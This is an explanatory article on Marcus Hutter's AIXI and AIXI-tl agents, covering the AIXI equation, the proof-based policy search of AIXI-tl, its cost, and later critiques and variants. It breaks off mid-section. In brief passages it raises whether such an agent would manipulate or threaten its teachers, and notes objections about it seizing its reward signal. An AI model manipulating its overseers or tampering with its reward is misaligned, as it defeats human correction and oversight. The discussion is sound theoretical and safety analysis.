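# AIXI-tl and the debate over whether it models a safe general agent

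## What is AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in March 2000. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter xi (ξ), Hutter's symbol for the agent's initial probabilities. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works, gives shorter programs more weight, drops those that experience contradicts, and takes the action that would earn the most reward on average across the remaining programs. No computer can carry out this calculation, so Hutter also defined AIXI-tl, a variant that considers only programs of limited length and running time. A computer could run AIXI-tl in principle, but one powerful enough could not be built in practice.

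AIXI is still a reference point in AI theory. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Google DeepMind's page for a textbook on the subject, calls it "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses it as an upper limit on how intelligent any machine could be. In 2002 and 2003, researchers argued on mailing lists over whether an agent of this kind would be safe, or even competent, if someone built it. Much of that argument depends on exact details of the definition.

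### Actions, percepts and rewards

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action, then receives a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a number). The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

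*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes the agent's percepts on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape. The arrangement is symmetrical except that only the agent has a task, which is to maximise the sum of its rewards.

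AIXI's horizon is how far ahead the agent counts rewards when it chooses an action. Hutter's example is an agent that plays one chess game after another, makes one move per cycle, and receives a reward of 1 only when it wins. If it considered only the next reward, it would play terribly, since hardly any single move wins a game. If it adds up rewards over a horizon much longer than a typical game, it will try to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can. In the simplest version of AIXI, the agent has a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles, and in cycle *k* it counts the rewards from *k* to *m*. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, regarded the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. One option in that paper was a horizon that grows with the agent's age, much as people seldom plan further ahead than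 they have already lived.

An agent that is uncertain what its actions will bring has to compare policies by their expected total reward. For each policy, it multiplies the total reward in every possible sequence of percepts up to the horizon by that sequence's probability, then adds the results. Suppose there are two actions and two possible percepts. A policy for three cycles must settle seven choices (one in the first cycle, two in the second, four in the third), so there are 128 policies to compare. For ten cycles there are 2<sup>1023</sup>. The number is finite, so if the probabilities are known, a program could in principle find the best policy by checking them all. The problem is harder when the probabilities are unknown.

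### Programs as hypotheses

To address that difficulty, Hutter used Solomonoff induction, a general method for predicting sequences that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose an unknown process produces data bit by bit. Solomonoff took as hypotheses all the programs for a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. He weighted each program by the probability of writing it by tossing a fair coin for every bit. A particular 3-bit program has probability 1/8, and a particular 5-bit program has probability 1/32. In general, a program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights make up the universal prior.

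New data permanently rule out every program whose output disagrees with them, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes an agent that starts by admitting every possible environment and narrows the class as it gathers data. More than one program always remains. After a thousand 1s in a row, for example, both "print 1s forever" and "print a thousand 1s and then 0s" survive. The second program needs extra bits to specify where the switch happens. The universal prior favors simpler explanations by giving longer programs less weight, and ten extra bits reduce a program's weight by a factor of 1,024.

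AIXI can model the parts of the world that look random even though its hypotheses are deterministic programs. Hutter argues that a noisy process is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones. A world with a coin in it, for example, corresponds to many programs, each with its own sequence of heads and tails built in, and each toss eliminates about half of them by weight.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the method's total error when it predicts a sequence of bits drawn from any computable probability distribution. The error at each step is the squared difference between the true probability of the next bit and the probability that the universal prior gives it. Summed over an infinite sequence, the expected errors total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true distribution, plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the expected error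 must shrink towards zero. The predictor needs no prior knowledge of the distribution, which only has to be computable.

The universal prior is a semimeasure, a probability assignment whose total may be less than one. Some programs print a few bits and then either halt or run forever without printing more. Their weight counts towards the bits they have printed but not towards either possible next bit, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 add up to slightly less than one.

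Solomonoff's predictor makes predictions but takes no actions. Hutter extended it to agents by using programs that take the agent's actions as input and output its percepts, including rewards. Each program represents a complete hypothetical world because it determines everything the agent would see and every reward it would get for a given sequence of actions.

### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the simplest version of AIXI on one line. In cycle *k* the agent takes the action

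$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *U* is the universal machine, *q* is a program, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The line is easiest to read from the right.

The sum at the right end runs over programs. The condition beneath it limits the sum to programs that, given the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub>, output exactly the percepts *o*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>m</sub>*r*<sub>m</sub>. The actions and percepts before cycle *k* have already happened, and the rest belong to an imagined future. The sum therefore gives the total weight of all programs that fit the past and would produce that future. Multiplying this weight by the future's total reward, shown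 in the square brackets, gives the future's contribution to the agent's expected total reward.

The chain to the left alternates between maximisation and summation. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for one cycle. They alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. The agent will see one more percept before it chooses its next action, and the best action may depend on that percept. Hutter compares this to the way a chess program looks ahead through moves and countermoves, except that an average over possible percepts replaces the opponent's best reply.

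The "arg max" at the far left returns the action that achieves the highest value, whereas an ordinary max would return the value. AIXI performs that action, receives a real percept, adds both to the history, and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

A proper average would divide by the total weight of the surviving programs. Hutter leaves this division out of the equation because it would scale every action's value by the same factor and so could not change which action has the highest value.

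### A worked example

Suppose that only two programs are left, and that the agent can go left or right.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Share of total | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

With a horizon of one cycle, going left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Going right has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. The agent goes right, although it assigns A four times the probability of B, because the reward for going right under B is ten times the reward for going left under A.

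Now suppose the agent goes right and receives 0. Program B predicted 10, so it no longer satisfies the condition under the sum, and A's share rises from 0.8 to 1. Left is now worth 1 and right is worth 0, so the agent goes left. The agent has learned from this reward without a separate learning rule.

A horizon of two cycles shows why the maximisations and averages must alternate. If the agent had to fix both moves in advance, its best plan would be to go right twice, worth 0.2 × 20 = 4.0. But it can instead go right, look at the reward, and then go left if A is true or right again if B is true. This brings 0 + 1 under A and 10 + 10 under B, for an expected total of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, which is 0.8 more than the best fixed plan.

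The same calculation explains why AIXI explores. If B instead gives a reward of 1 for left and 4 for right, left has the higher expected reward over a single cycle, 1.0 against 0.8. But left is uninformative, since both programs now predict a reward of 1 for it. Over two cycles, trying right first is better: the expected total is 0.8 × (0 + 1) + 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, against 2.0 for starting with left. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in general, AIXI needs no curiosity bonus. It explores when it expects the information to increase later rewards by more than the reward it gives up now, and it stops once it is sure enough.

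AIXI is optimal in the sense that, as Genewein and colleagues put it, it achieves the highest expected total reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. It does not get the highest reward in every environment. In the example, if A is the true world, the agent loses a reward by first stepping right, and a crude device that always goes left would have done better.

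### What Hutter set out to do in 2000

Hutter first described AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a 62-page report from Munich. He started from the view that most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence amount to pursuing a goal, or more precisely to maximising some measure of success. An AI system ought to be useful to people, but its designers usually know neither the exact goal nor the environment in advance. The report proposed to solve both problems formally, by which Hutter meant giving a rigorous mathematical definition that singles out one solution, whether or not anyone can carry it out.

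Hutter built AIXI by combining two existing theories. Decision theory finds the best actions when the agent knows the probabilities, as in backgammon. Solomonoff's theory handles unknown probabilities, but only where the agent has no influence on what happens, as in weather forecasting. AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior in place of the true probabilities that decision theory requires.

The definition of AIXI ignores limits on computing power. Hutter argued that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody had stated precisely what those problems were. On this view, AIXI is the first proper statement of the problem of AI, and the remaining task is to find efficient ways of solving it. Hutter also wanted the theory to apply to agents in rich surroundings. The illustrative figures in the 2003 account allow about 2<sup>32</sup>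 cycles in a lifetime and 2<sup>65536</sup> possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent almost never meets the same situation twice. Many learning algorithms of the time depended on a small set of recurring situations, whereas AIXI uses the whole history.

Hutter's central claim went further than his proofs. He wrote that "we expect" the agent to be universally optimal, meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster, measured in cycles of interaction. He supported this with a theorem that the agent's predictions converge on the truth, as Solomonoff's do. As he noted, the theorem covers only events that actually happen. To choose an action, the agent must also evaluate futures that its own choices will prevent, and its predictions about those may stay wrong indefinitely. For example, an agent that never turns right may never learn what is there. A referee, in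 a comment Hutter reproduces on a web page for the paper, suggested that the theory might inspire the field for years or even decades if the claims were true.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To apply the equation, a computer would have to find every program that fits the history. It could run all programs side by side and compare their outputs with what the agent has seen. Some would fail quickly. Others would not have printed their next percept after a billion steps, and they might print it one step later or never. Telling these cases apart is the halting problem, which no general method can solve.

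So the computer can only approach the weights from below, adding each program once its output proves to fit. If the worked example included a third program, 2 bits long, that had not yet produced its output, that program's weight would be 1/4, more than A and B have together. If it eventually printed a percept that fits, it could reverse the agent's choice. Hutter described the resulting procedure as producing a series of trial answers that eventually settles on the right action, with no way to tell when it has done so. Leike and Hutter later showed that AIXI in its standard form can't be computed even in this weaker sense. AIXI-tl avoids this problem by giving every program a time limit.

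### What the definition leaves open

AIXI's equation doesn't specify where the reward comes from. The reward is a number that arrives with each observation, and the agent maximises it whatever it stands for. In the 2000 report Hutter assumed that people would supply it, since "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", but this assumption is not part of the agent's definition. AIXI models what its trainers meant by a reward only so far as this helps it predict the next one. In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and proposed a reward that would combine the robot's own condition, such as its battery level, with praise and punishment from teachers. In the same article he listed questions about how such a robot would behave, including whether it would manipulate or threaten its teachers, and called some of them "imperative to be rigorously investigated before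 risking this experiment".

The definition also leaves out the agent's hardware. In Hutter's model, the agent computes on a private tape that the environment can neither read nor change, and the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. Writers on the subject call this assumption the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. But a real machine's memory and processor are physical objects, and anything in its surroundings, including its own arm, can damage or alter them. AIXI cannot work this out by finding a program that fully describes its situation. Genewein and colleagues explain that every hypothesis AIXI considers is computable but AIXI is not, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI itself.

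## How does AIXI-tl work?

AIXI-tl is a procedure for choosing among policies. Before its first action, it collects every policy program of at most *l* bits that it can prove never overstates the reward it will earn. In each cycle, it runs these programs for up to *t* steps each and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest reward estimate. Hutter first described the construction in the 2000 report and set it out again, step by step, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The limits *t* and *l* apply to policies, but many later descriptions apply them to AIXI's hypotheses about the world, which gives a different agent.

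### Why Hutter did not simply limit the hypotheses

Some of the programs that represent possible worlds in AIXI's equation may run forever. The obvious repair is to drop every world program that is longer than *l* bits or needs more than *t* steps. A finite list remains, every program on it stops, and a computer could apply the rest of the equation as it stands. Hutter worked out what this would cost. Up to a constant factor, the number of steps per cycle is

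$$(A \cdot E)^{h} \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

where *A* is the number of possible actions, *E* the number of possible percepts, and *h* the number of cycles to the horizon. The first factor counts the futures the agent has to examine. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of 100 cycles, it is 4<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>. Limiting the world programs does nothing to reduce it, because the agent still plans by listing every future.

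Hutter objected more to the agent's weak performance guarantee than to its computing time. He could show that the agent does as well as any agent that knows the probabilities and searches every future, provided it gets 2<sup>l</sup> times as much computing time. But searching every future is a bad way to plan. In chess, the result means that the agent will beat any player that examines all continuations by brute force in *t* steps, and such a player is very poor if *t* is at all reasonable. Hutter wrote that the agent would be "practically useless" even without the factor of 2<sup>l</sup>. Good chess programs ignore most continuations and reuse work from earlier moves, so a guarantee about brute-force search does not apply to them.

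A second difficulty is that some environments are slow to compute, so a time limit on hypotheses could exclude the true one. Hutter's examples are a game against a sophisticated opponent and the chemistry of biological molecules. A time limit is adequate for pure prediction, as Hutter noted in the shorter paper of December 2000, because a predictor does not have to plan.

### The best vote

Hutter therefore put the limits on policies. Suppose some program of at most *l* bits behaves intelligently and needs at most *t* steps per cycle. AI research rests on the hope that such a program exists for some reasonable *l* and *t*. Hutter wanted an algorithm that does at least as well as that program without anyone having to write the program first. Ideally the algorithm would also need only *t* steps per cycle, but that may be impossible, so he settled for about 2<sup>l</sup> × *t*, enough to run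 every candidate program of the permitted length.

A candidate can be any program that reads the history and outputs an action. It might contain a chess engine, a physics simulator or random instructions. It can keep notes on its private work tape and continue from them in the next cycle, which the agent with limited hypotheses could not do. Hutter compared the idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The difficulty is identifying a good program among the candidates.

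One option would be a majority vote, in which every candidate has some influence on the action. Hutter chose what he called a "best vote", in which the single best candidate decides. The agent then needs a score for each candidate. The natural score is the one AIXI itself would use, the total reward that policy *p* can expect across all the world programs that fit the history:

$$V_p = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \left( r_k + \cdots + r_m \right)$$

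Here *q* runs over the world programs that fit the history so far, and the rewards are those that *p* would receive in *q*. The sum includes world programs of every length and speed, so no computer can calculate it.

### Programs that estimate their own reward

Since the agent can't calculate the scores, Hutter required each candidate program to estimate its own score. He called such a program an extended chronological program. In every cycle, it outputs an action and a number *w*, its estimate of the total reward its policy will earn from then until the horizon. "Chronological" means that the program must output each action before it can read the percept that follows.

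Hutter also had to extend the input to include the agent's past actions as well as its percepts. A policy that has controlled the agent from the start can work out those actions itself, but a candidate in AIXI-tl can't, because the agent may have been following other candidates. For example, a chess-playing candidate that would have opened with the queen's pawn may have to continue a game that began with the king's pawn. Hutter kept such candidates in the competition because one of them may have the best plan for the rest of the game.

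If the agent simply obeyed the highest estimate, a very short program could take control by printing an enormous number beside an arbitrary action. A program that calculated its prospects carefully would lose to it every time. Hutter's remedy is a condition called valid approximation. A program satisfies it if, in every cycle and after every possible history,

$$w \le V_p$$

In words, the program's estimate never exceeds the expected reward its policy would really earn. The condition allows estimates that are too low.

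The worked example from the previous section shows the effect. World program A has weight 1/8 and gives a reward of 1 for going left, while B has weight 1/32 and gives 10 for going right. With a horizon of one cycle, a policy that goes left is worth 1/8 × 1 = 0.125, and a policy that goes right is worth 1/32 × 10 = 0.3125. (The earlier figures of 0.8 and 2.0 are these values divided by the total weight.) Suppose there are three candidates:

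| Candidate | Action | Its estimate *w* | Its true value | Estimate permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1,000 | 0.125 | No |
| 2 | Left | 0.12 | 0.125 | Yes |
| 3 | Right | 0.30 | 0.3125 | Yes |

The condition rules out candidate 1, which would otherwise control the agent. Candidate 3 wins instead, and the agent goes right, as AIXI would. But if candidate 3 could establish an estimate of only 0.10, candidate 2 would win with 0.12, and the agent would go left even though going right is worth more than twice as much. AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest guaranteed reward, which may not be the best action.

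### How a program can prove its estimates

Hutter required a formal proof, in a fixed system of logic, that the program satisfies the condition. The agent cannot check this by trial because there are too many possible histories, and it cannot calculate the true value for even one of them.

Such proofs exist because a computer can approach the true value from below, as it can AIXI's weights. For example, it can run the world programs for a million steps and add up the weighted rewards from those that have produced percepts as far as the horizon. If rewards are never negative, programs that finish later can only raise the total, so the partial total is a lower limit on the true value. A policy that calculates its estimate this way never overestimates, and a proof can show this from how the program is built, without checking each history. More computing time brings the lower limit closer to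 the true value.

Hutter assumed that rewards are never negative, and Katayama (2018) points out in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* that only AIXI-tl needs this assumption. If a world program that had not yet finished could give a reward of −1,000, the partial total could be higher than the full one. Like AIXI's equation, the score also leaves out division by the total weight, but AIXI-tl's construction depends on this omission. A newly discovered world program that fits the past but gives no reward would lower an average, so a partial calculation could be too high.

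A candidate can count a world program without running it. Some of the short programs that carry the most weight are extremely slow. Hutter's analogy is calculating the digits of π, for which there are short, slow programs and longer, faster ones. If a candidate can prove that a slow world program must deliver at least a certain reward, it can include that reward in its estimate. The limit of *t* steps therefore restricts how long a candidate can reason but does not rule out any particular world.

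Hutter also described candidate programs that check their own estimates. In each cycle, such a program tries to prove that its estimate for the current situation is not too high, and it outputs 0 if it fails. An estimate of 0 can never be too high because rewards are never negative. The whole program is then easy to prove valid, because its code shows that it never outputs an unproved estimate above 0.

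### The algorithm

AIXI-tl has three settings: the maximum program length *l*, the maximum number of steps per cycle *t*, and a maximum proof length, which Hutter wrote as *l*<sub>P</sub>. His nine steps come down to these six:

1. Generate every string of bits up to the maximum proof length. Keep those that are correct proofs that some program satisfies valid approximation, and keep the programs they refer to.
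2. Discard every program longer than *l* bits.
3. Add a timer to each remaining program. If the program has not produced an action and an estimate within *t* steps, stop it for that cycle and substitute an arbitrary action with an estimate of 0.
4. Run all the programs on the history so far, letting each continue from where it left off in the previous cycle.
5. Perform the action of the program with the highest estimate.
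6. Receive the next percept, add it to the history, and return to step 4.

The agent carries out the first three steps once, before it acts, and repeats the rest in every cycle. Its built-in theorem prover stays the same throughout and cannot improve itself. *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) lists this as a major difference between AIXI-tl and the agent it proposes, which can rewrite any part of its own code.

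AIXI-tl searches all programs of a given length and chooses the best one again in every cycle, so a different program can win each time. One message in the *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of mailing-list posts on Hutter's website, describes the search fairly, but its phrase "finally choosing the best one and running it" wrongly suggests a single final choice. Each new winner has to continue from whatever situation the previous one left, which Hutter saw as a possible problem. Replacing a chess player with a better one is usually an advantage between games, but it is hard to take over another player's game halfway through. Similarly, a program that has steered events towards its own speciality may be difficult to replace before the episode ends.

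Hutter thought the procedure captured one aspect of human thinking. A person also considers several responses, estimates their consequences as well as time allows, and picks the one that looks best. But people do not insist on rigorous proof or begin by listing every possible behavior. Hutter therefore thought AIXI-tl was inferior to human thinking in the computing time it needs, but not in the quality of its output.

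Hutter expected AIXI-tl's behavior to converge on AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. The qualification is needed because, as Leike and Hutter later pointed out, two actions may have exactly the same value. Ever better approximations could then switch between them indefinitely, without settling on the one AIXI would take. They also proved that enough computation can still produce an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best possible.

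### What it would cost to run

The algorithm is short, consisting of a fixed block of code and three settings, but running it takes a lot of computation. Each cycle takes on the order of 2<sup>l</sup> × *t* steps, because there are up to about 2<sup>l</sup> programs and each may run for *t* steps.

If *l* = 100 and *t* = one billion, AIXI-tl needs about 2<sup>100</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup>, or 1.3 × 10<sup>39</sup>, steps per cycle. A computer that performed 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would take about 40 trillion years to choose one action, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

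A program of 100 bits takes up less than 13 bytes, about enough to store a twelve-letter word. Each additional bit doubles the time. For programs of one kilobyte, about 8,000 bits, the factor of 2<sup>l</sup> alone is around 10<sup>2408</sup>. Increasing *t* has a much smaller effect, since doubling the time allowed to each program only doubles the total.

The proof search takes even more computation, although the agent performs it only once. There are 2<sup>*l*<sub>P</sub></sup> strings to check, and checking each takes a number of steps proportional to the square of its length. The proofs must be longer than the programs, because the statement that a program is valid has to include the program. With a maximum proof length of 1,000 bits, which is far too short for a realistic proof, the search would take about 10<sup>307</sup> steps. Hutter acknowledged that the search would typically take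 much more computation than all the cycles that followed.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the research group in which Hutter worked, wrote in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) that constants beyond 2<sup>500</sup> "do not even make sense within this universe". He was discussing two related search methods, but AIXI-tl's proof search also takes more than 2<sup>500</sup> steps if proofs may be longer than 500 bits.

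Hutter knew of a theoretical way to avoid the factor of 2<sup>l</sup>. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a method that searches for proofs about what a program computes and how long it takes. On large enough problems, it needs at most about five times as long as the fastest program with a provable running time. But the proof search adds a fixed delay, which Schmidhuber warned could also be huge. Hutter also suggested replacing blind enumeration with better theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He thought a direct implementation of AIXI-tl might be possible in toy environments at best. The approximations of AIXI that researchers have run use other methods.

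### Two agents with the same name

AI safety writers often use "AIXI-tl" to mean a version of AIXI that considers a limited set of hypotheses. In an entry on AIXI for the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that the tl variant considers only hypotheses shorter than *l* that a computer can evaluate within time *t*. In a separate entry, he defined it the same way and added that it would require "an unphysically large finite computer", whereas AIXI would require an infinite one.

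The academic survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also describes AIXI-tl as considering only models of environments up to length *l*. Katayama reads Hutter the same way and proposes an alternative that represents worlds in a programming language whose programs always stop, which removes the need for limits on time or length. Katayama calls the result more powerful than AIXI-tl because it covers more environments. That comparison holds for an agent with limited hypotheses but does not carry over directly to Hutter's agent, since valid approximation measures every policy against the full universal prior.

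The agent these writers describe is close to the one that Hutter examined first and rejected. The table calls it environment-bounded AIXI.

| | Hutter's AIXI-tl | Environment-bounded AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| What *t* and *l* limit | Policies | Hypotheses about the world |
| How it chooses an action | Obeys the policy with the highest proved estimate | Searches all futures up to the horizon |
| Needs a theorem prover | Yes | No |
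| Steps per cycle | About 2<sup>l</sup> × *t* | About 2<sup>l</sup> × *t* × the number of futures |
| Worlds longer than *l* bits | Count towards a policy's value | Excluded from the start |

The two agents are easy to confuse, partly because both running times contain 2<sup>l</sup> × *t*. For instance, the 2022 survey gives *t* × 2<sup>l</sup> as the running time of the environment-bounded agent, but that is Hutter's figure for the other agent.

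Some later arguments apply to only one of the two agents. For example, commenters on the forum post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* (Soares, 2014) disputed how much it harms AIXI-tl to treat any universe that takes more than *l* bits to describe as impossible. The environment-bounded agent does this, but Hutter's does not, although its policies may be unable to prove much about such a universe.

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, another forum post, depends on Hutter's definition. It describes a game in which the agent sees a 512-bit string and chooses between two buttons, 0 and 1. After pressing one, the agent sees a second string. SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, turns this second string into the first. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Pressing 1 always earns a dollar, so the agent should keep pressing 1.

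The post argues that AIXI-tl may fail to learn this. In every past round, the agent could confirm that the first string came from the second. In the current round, it has not yet seen the second string and can't prove that one exists. It therefore can't prove that the simplest explanation of the earlier rounds still fits, and its estimates have to rely on explanations that treat the current round as an exception. Experience never corrects this because it happens in every round. A commenter replied that the strings have no bearing on which button gives the reward, so the agent should do no worse than if they were random noise. The reply has some force, because the agent would prefer button 0 only if the shortest explanations that make an exception of the current round also reversed the reward in that round, and the post says only that "maybe" they would in some programming languages. Still,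 the post identifies a real weakness in AIXI-tl, which gives a policy no credit for a regularity that is very probably true but that the policy cannot prove.

The 2003 dispute over whether AIXI-tl could cooperate with a copy of itself also concerns Hutter's agent, because it compares AIXI-tl with rival policies under the same limits. The objections about seizing the reward signal and about the agent's own body apply to both agents, because each judges its actions by the rewards in AIXI's equation and assumes, as AIXI does, that its computation takes place outside the world.

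## What does the proof that AIXI-tl is optimal establish?

Hutter proved that AIXI-tl is at least as good as every other program within the same limits on length and time, provided that a short enough proof shows that the other program never overestimates its reward. Here "good" refers to the reward that a program can be proved to earn, which may be far below the reward it would actually earn. AIXI-tl also takes its standard of value from AIXI, and later results weakened the case that AIXI itself is optimal.

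### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any program that is at most *l* bits long, needs at most *t* steps per cycle, and has a proof of valid approximation no longer than *l*<sub>P</sub> bits. Hutter showed that AIXI-tl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such program. He defined this ordering by the programs' estimates of their own future reward. AIXI-tl, with estimate *w*, ranks at least as high as a rival with estimate *w*′ if

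$$w_k \ge w'_k \quad \text{in every cycle } k \text{ and after every possible history}$$

The proof is short. AIXI-tl always follows the candidate with the highest estimate and adopts that estimate as its own, so its estimate is at least as high as any other candidate's.

A good program can have a low estimate, however. A program might play excellent chess but always output an estimate of 0. It never overestimates, so the theorem covers it if it is short and fast enough. But the theorem guarantees only that AIXI-tl's estimate will be at least 0, which is true of any agent when rewards are never negative. Hutter acknowledged that AIXI-tl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high estimates, and that some programs might find good actions quickly but take far too long to justify them. He doubted that a sophisticated program could find good actions without some justification,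 but he accepted that the justification might not translate into a useful estimate. A chess player, for example, may have good reasons for a move without being able to prove anything about expected reward across all computable worlds.

The theorem also does not cover some other good programs. These programs never overestimate their reward, but the chosen system of logic either cannot prove this or needs more than *l*<sub>P</sub> bits to do so. AIXI-tl discards them before the first cycle, however well they would have performed. Raising *l*<sub>P</sub> admits more programs, but each extra bit at least doubles the work of the proof search, and no increase can admit a program that has no proof.

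AIXI-tl can also earn less than its own estimate, because it may switch candidates. Suppose candidate P proves in the first cycle that its plan will earn at least 10 if the agent carries it through. In the second cycle P runs out of time, so the timer replaces its estimate with 0. Candidate Q, whose plan is worth 1, takes over with an estimate of 1. The agent earns 1, although it would have earned at least 10 by staying with P. This is consistent with the theorem, since AIXI-tl had the highest estimate in both cycles.

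### Whether AIXI-tl belongs to its own comparison class

AIXI-tl is not one of the programs that the theorem compares it with, because it needs about 2<sup>l</sup> × *t* steps per cycle and those programs may use only *t*. It can also fail valid approximation, as in the example above, where its first estimate was 10. Its length would not exclude it when *l* is large, since its code is a fixed block plus three numbers.

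The theorem therefore doesn't show that AIXI-tl uses its computing power well. A different program with 2<sup>l</sup> × *t* steps per cycle might do much better. Hutter suspected that no agent could match all these rivals in only *t* steps. In support, he cited a similar limit in probability theory, where no distribution computable within a given time is universal for all the others computable within that time.

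Hutter's abstract describes AIXI-tl as "effectively more intelligent than any other time t and length l bounded agent". The word "effectively" refers to the ordering by estimates, and the abstract does not mention the condition about proofs.

### A simple policy that AIXI-tl may miss

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a hash game in which requiring proof can keep the agent from using the best policy. Always pressing 1 earns the reward every time, and a policy that does this is tiny, fast and impossible to improve on. But the agent sees only a 512-bit string and must act before it sees the 256-bit string from which SHA-512 produced it.

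The post argues that AIXI would usually press 1. With unlimited computation, it can try all 2<sup>256</sup> possible second strings and confirm that one of them fits, so the simple explanation of the earlier rounds also fits the current one. A candidate in AIXI-tl has no time for this search. It can only verify explanations that write out the current string as 512 arbitrary bits instead of deriving it from 256. These explanations are about 256 bits longer, so they have only about 2<sup>−256</sup> of the simple explanation's weight. The candidates then compete on these tiny weights, and quirks of the programming language could favor the wrong button.

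Another participant replied to the commenter who compared the strings to noise, asking what would happen if the agent had a reliable test and it showed that the current string was not a hash. The agent would then have reason to suspect that the game had changed. According to the reply, AIXI-tl treats the absence of a proof like a failed test. An explanation on which all the strings are noise would not single out the current round, but it needs about 512 extra bits for every past round, so its weight soon becomes negligible.

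Even for Hutter's version of AIXI-tl, the argument works only if the hidden strings are long compared with *l*, a condition that the post does not mention. AIXI-tl runs every program of up to *l* bits. If *l* leaves room for an extra 256 bits, then for each possible second string, some program has that string written into its code. In each round, one of these programs contains the right string. It can check the string with a single calculation and prove a high estimate for pressing 1. Hidden strings longer than *l*, with a suitable scrambling function, would make the problem hard for AIXI-tl again.

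With that repair, the game does not contradict Hutter's theorem. The policy of always pressing 1 has only a tiny provable estimate, and AIXI-tl's estimate is at least as high even when it presses 0.

Hutter considered messages encrypted with RSA, a standard method whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. AIXI could learn to decrypt such messages in few cycles, because the procedure is extremely slow but has a short description. In theory, AIXI-tl could find the factors once, during its setup, but this would take impractically long. The hash game doesn't allow this even in theory, because each round uses a new string.

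### Katayama's alternative

Katayama used a language in which every program stops, but this removes only one obstacle to computing AIXI. There are still infinitely many world programs, and the action values that the agent compares may have infinitely many digits. Katayama's agent, UCAI ("Unlimited Computable AI"), therefore calculates each value digit by digit. Long programs have so little weight that they affect only the later digits, so the agent can ignore them once the earlier digits show which action is better.

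If two actions have exactly the same value, this comparison never ends. Katayama avoids this by reducing each program's weight by a random fraction, for example at most one part in 2<sup>64</sup>, which makes an exact tie almost impossible. Katayama proved that this change makes the choice of action computable with probability 1, and that a computer can calculate the values to any precision even without it.

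UCAI is more powerful than AIXI-tl only in that it considers a wider range of worlds, which includes any Turing machine with a time limit. Katayama did not prove that UCAI earns more reward than AIXI-tl. UCAI also has no fixed limit on how long it takes to act, but given a deadline, it can choose at random among the actions that look best so far.

UCAI still cannot consider every computable world. The reason is in Leike and Hutter's paper on computability, which proved that no version of AIXI is computable. If AIXI were computable, a world could simulate it. This world could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first did anything else. The world would be one of AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI would eventually learn that its own policy brought no reward and that a different action had a real chance of bringing more. AIXI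 would then take an action that AIXI would not take, which is a contradiction. A computable agent avoids this contradiction only if its hypotheses leave out the world that simulates it and rewards it for departing from its policy.

### A universal machine that makes AIXI dogmatic

AIXI-tl's estimates must not exceed a value calculated from the universal prior. That prior depends on the choice of universal machine, which is much like a choice of programming language. A world with a short program in one language may need a long one in another. The choice makes a limited difference for prediction because a compiler can translate between the languages, so program lengths and the limit on the number of errors change by at most a constant.

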